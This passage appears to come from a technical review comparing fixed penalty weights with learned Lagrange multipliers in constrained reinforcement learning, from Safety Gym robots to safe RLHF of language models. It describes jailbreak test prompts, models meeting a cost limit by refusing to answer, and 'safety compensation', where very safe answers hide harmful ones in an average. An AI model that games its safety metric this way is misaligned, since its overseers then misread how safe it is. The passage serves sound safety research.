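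No published study appears to train some agents with fixed penalties and others with learned multipliers and then compare their violations under changed conditions. The diabetes study had no agent with a fixed penalty, and the 2025 study of hidden dynamics used a fixed weight only as part of a larger system. The claim that either approach generalizes better is therefore untested.

An experiment to fill this gap would have to match the agents on training cost. Otherwise, it would mostly measure which method happened to end further below the limit. Researchers would train one group of PPO agents with a learned multiplier at a limit of 25, and another with a fixed penalty tuned to bring average cost to 25 on the same task. They would train two more groups in the same way at a cost of 15, to test whether a margin below the limit helps. Ten seeds per group would allow for variation between runs.

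The researchers would then freeze all the policies and test them on PointButton2 after training on PointButton1, and on the original task with lower friction. Each policy would need many test episodes because a few bad ones can dominate the average. Tetteh and Fleming's results for CPO on PointGoal1 imply a standard deviation of about 40 between episodes. The average over 100 episodes would then have a standard error of 4, too large to detect a difference of a few units, while 1,000 episodes would reduce it to about 1.3. Running 1,000 episodes for each of ten policies takes ten million steps, less than a third of one training run in Spoor and colleagues' revised study.

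Either approach could comply better in a new environment. An agent with a learned multiplier often exceeds the cost limit for part of its training, so it may have more practice at getting out of hazards. But its final policy may come from a moment when the multiplier was unusually low or high. If the matched agents had the same costs after the environment changed, a designer could ignore generalization when choosing between the two approaches.

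Another part of the experiment would let the agents keep learning in the new environment. One group would start with its multiplier from the old environment, another would start with a multiplier of zero, and a third would keep its old fixed penalty. The experiment would measure each group's total excess cost before it returned to the limit, and whether the fixed-penalty agents returned to it at all.

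## The same comparison in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second network trained on people's choices of the more helpful answer in each pair. A cost model learns in a similar way to score harm. The designer can either subtract a fixed multiple of the cost score from the reward or set a limit on the average cost score.

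Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined RLHF with a cost limit and a learned multiplier, and compared the result with fixed penalties. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds, and the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new training data and new reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers added prompts written to attack the model.

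### The multiplier in Safe RLHF

Crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe or unsafe and ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness. The cost model learned from both the labels and the rankings, so a score above 0 means the model classifies an answer as harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score 0 or less, but they judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average score instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

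They updated the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\hat J_k$$

Here Ĵ is a moving average of cost minus the limit, and α is the step size. The logarithm keeps λ above zero but makes a small λ slow to increase. With α = 0.04 and Ĵ = 5, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 only to 0.102. Getting from 0.1 back to 1 takes about 45 updates, compared with five under the ordinary rule. A model that has been well under the limit for a long time could therefore drift over it and incur only a small penalty at first.

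Dai and colleagues plotted λ and the moving average of cost for the first round of training, in which λ started at 1. They report that λ was smaller once the model met the limit, and say this kept the model from becoming needlessly cautious. The method is designed to behave this way, but the plot covers only that round.

### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their gains were smaller than those of the learned multiplier.

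The results are sensitive to the weight, as they were for the robots. A language model can comply by refusing to answer, much as a robot can comply by standing still. The claim that no fixed weight matches a learned multiplier is less well supported. The grid has no values between 2 and 5, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. The outcome was also measured as a win rate, which does not show which models exceeded the cost limit.

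The runs may also have differed in the relative strength of the drift penalty, which RLHF applies when the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Safe RLHF divides the combined reward and cost by 1 + λ and keeps the drift penalty at the same strength whatever λ is. The formula for the fixed weights has no such division. If the fixed-weight runs followed it as printed, a weight of 100 would have made the drift penalty almost irrelevant, which may have caused some of the damage from heavy weights.

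### Computing the weight in advance

The drift penalty also changes what a fixed weight can do in theory. For each λ there is now only one best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

π_ref is the starting model, x is the prompt, y is the answer and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The ties in the earlier two-policy example cannot occur here, so training with a fixed weight of λ*, the optimal multiplier, gives the constrained optimum.

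*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this to find λ* before training. Substituting the best policy into the Lagrangian gives a function of λ alone:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\right)$$

The only model that appears in D is the starting model, so a developer can score a set of that model's answers, find the λ that minimizes D, and train once with that weight. This gives a fixed penalty that takes the cost limit into account without a sweep over penalty weights.

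An example from *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows how exact the weight has to be. A model has one prompt and two possible answers. The more helpful answer earns a reward of 1, but the model may give it at most 30% of the time, which is also the starting model's rate. With β = 0.05, λ* is 1. By the formula above, the model gives the restricted answer 76% of the time with a weight of 0.9 and 5% of the time with a weight of 1.1. With β = 0.5, the same weights give 34% and 26%. A stronger drift penalty makes the weight easier to choose but keeps the model closer to where it started.

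Li and colleagues object that the formula assumes the policy can take any form, which may not hold for a trained network. The estimate of D can also be poor. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few rare answers can determine the estimate. Their experiment did not include a multiplier computed in advance, so it does not show whether using one leads to fewer violations.

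*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) combines a fixed penalty weight with an adjustable one. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked answers without a reinforcement learning loop. The researchers first trained a model with λ fixed at 2, then let λ adjust for 20 steps. λ rose at first because the model trained at the fixed weight was over the limit, then fell once the model complied. The fixed weight had brought the model close enough to the limit that it complied after less than an hour of further training.

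### A case for the fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reach the opposite conclusion from Dai and colleagues. They argue that a Lagrangian method guarantees compliance only on average over training. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses the exact penalty described earlier, subtracting a constant times the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit.

They prove that a large enough constant keeps the violation below any chosen ε. The policy with the best penalized score does at least as well as the constrained optimum, so its penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards lie between −R and R, that extra reward is at most 2R, so a constant of 2R/ε is enough. (The printed theorem requires only half this constant, which would be enough if rewards were never negative.) In practice they chose a moderate constant by testing several values, so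 they did not avoid tuning.

Human evaluators compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98.

Pandit and colleagues changed both the penalty and the cost model, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They trained the new cost model on jailbreak examples and also used it to score the jailbreak test. If only the penalty had differed, the results would be strong evidence for fixed penalties, including under changed conditions.

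*Leash* (2025) is a cleaner comparison on a less serious constraint, the length of a reasoning model's answers. Its cost is a count of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so it doesn't depend on a learned model that could be wrong. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the learned λ rose over roughly the first 100 steps while answers were too long, then decayed. With a constant λ, the penalty was smoother but could not adapt. Both penalties behaved as they did in the robot experiments, but results for a length target are little evidence about harm.

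### When the cost score is wrong

In Safety Gym, a robot is either in a hazard or not, but language-model training relies on a cost model to estimate whether an answer violates the constraint. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the cost model classified between 85% and 96% of answers correctly, depending on the round. Its errors affect fixed penalties and Lagrangian training differently.

Suppose a cost model scores every answer 2 points too high. A fixed penalty lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. With a learned multiplier, the extra 2 points count toward the limit, so the multiplier rises until the language model is 2 points safer than the designer asked. If the cost model instead doubles every score and the limit is 0, the constraint doesn't change and the multiplier settles at half its former value, but a fixed penalty becomes twice as large.

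Pandit and colleagues claim that the Safe RLHF cost model often rates safe answers as unsafe. They say it reacts to words such as "dangerous" and scored a harmless reply about lock-picking as unsafe. On 1,000 prompts, it rated only 94 of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored the published Safe RLHF model with the published cost model and found 91% of its answers safe, compared with 9% in Pandit and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompts, but such a large gap is hard to explain by prompts alone, so Pandit and colleagues may have applied the cost model or its cutoff differently.

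Their theoretical explanation also has a gap. They argue that comparisons between answers outnumber safety labels, since five answers give ten pairs but only five labels, and that they can push a safe answer's score above 0. But in the training formula that Dai and colleagues printed, every pair includes the labels of both its answers, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. At a score of 0, the labels then push a safe answer's score down harder than the comparisons push it up. The cost model may still overreact to certain words, but this argument doesn't explain why.

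### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost hides violations more easily in language-model training than in Safety Gym. A robot's episode cannot cost less than 0, so under a limit of 25 a perfectly safe episode can offset at most 25 units of excess in other episodes. A cost model's score has no minimum. Peng and colleagues illustrate what they call "safety compensation" with two answers that score −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although half of its answers are harmful.

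A fixed penalty on the raw score has the same flaw, because it rewards the model for making a safe answer safer. To avoid this, RePO penalizes only harmful answers, each by its own score, and trains on the rest using reward alone. The penalty weight λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful answer and never falls. Once λ reaches its cap, RePO is in effect a fixed-weight penalty on harmful answers.

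Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. GPT-4 evaluated a different, smaller set of prompts than the cost model did, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
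| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Both Safe RLHF models had average costs far below the limit of 0, yet the cost model still rated 9% and 23% of their answers as harmful. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but RePO gave fewer than half as many harmful answers, which is good evidence that the form of the constraint matters. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter limit for Safe RLHF might have closed part of the gap.

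Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of penalizing only harmful answers, but RePO's multiplier also follows a different rule. For Alpaca-7B, they used the published Safe RLHF model instead of training their own. They did not include a version with a constant weight on harmful answers.

Other researchers have kept the limit but changed what it applies to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the constraint on average cost with a probabilistic guarantee, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. The high-confidence method still relies on a learned cost model, so it too can certify answers that a person would call harmful.

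### Oscillation and the version that gets released

Li and colleagues found that the ordinary updates of policy and multiplier oscillated without converging in their two-answer example. They then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their own method met the constraint, and the ordinary multiplier updates produced a less safe model.

The experiment used step sizes chosen to make the ordinary rule unstable. Compared with Safe RLHF, the policy's step size was about five times as large and the multiplier's was 12 to 50 times as large. The experiment therefore shows that multipliers can destabilize language-model training, as they do with robots, but not that they usually do. It did not include an agent with a fixed penalty.

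Their remedy resembles the one that worked for robots. It replaces the latest excess g_t in the ordinary update rule with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which adds the change since the previous update. Over training, these changes sum to the latest excess, so the multiplier gains a proportional term like the one in PID control, with the same coefficient as the integral term.

Swings may be milder at ordinary settings. A language model finishes its answers before the next update, so its cost estimates lack the delay found in Safety Gym, although the moving average in Safe RLHF reintroduces some delay.

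Overshoot also does less damage in language-model training than on a physical robot, because a harmful answer hurts nobody unless somebody reads it, and most of these answers go only to the reward and cost models. The crowdworkers who labelled answers between rounds did read some, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular in-person meetings to protect the workers' mental health. A well-chosen fixed penalty leads to fewer violations during training, but that advantage matters less here.

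The final model matters more because a developer usually releases the last version, and an oscillating multiplier can leave that version unsafe. Testing several saved versions before release would catch an unsafe one, as long as the test doesn't rely on the cost model used in training.
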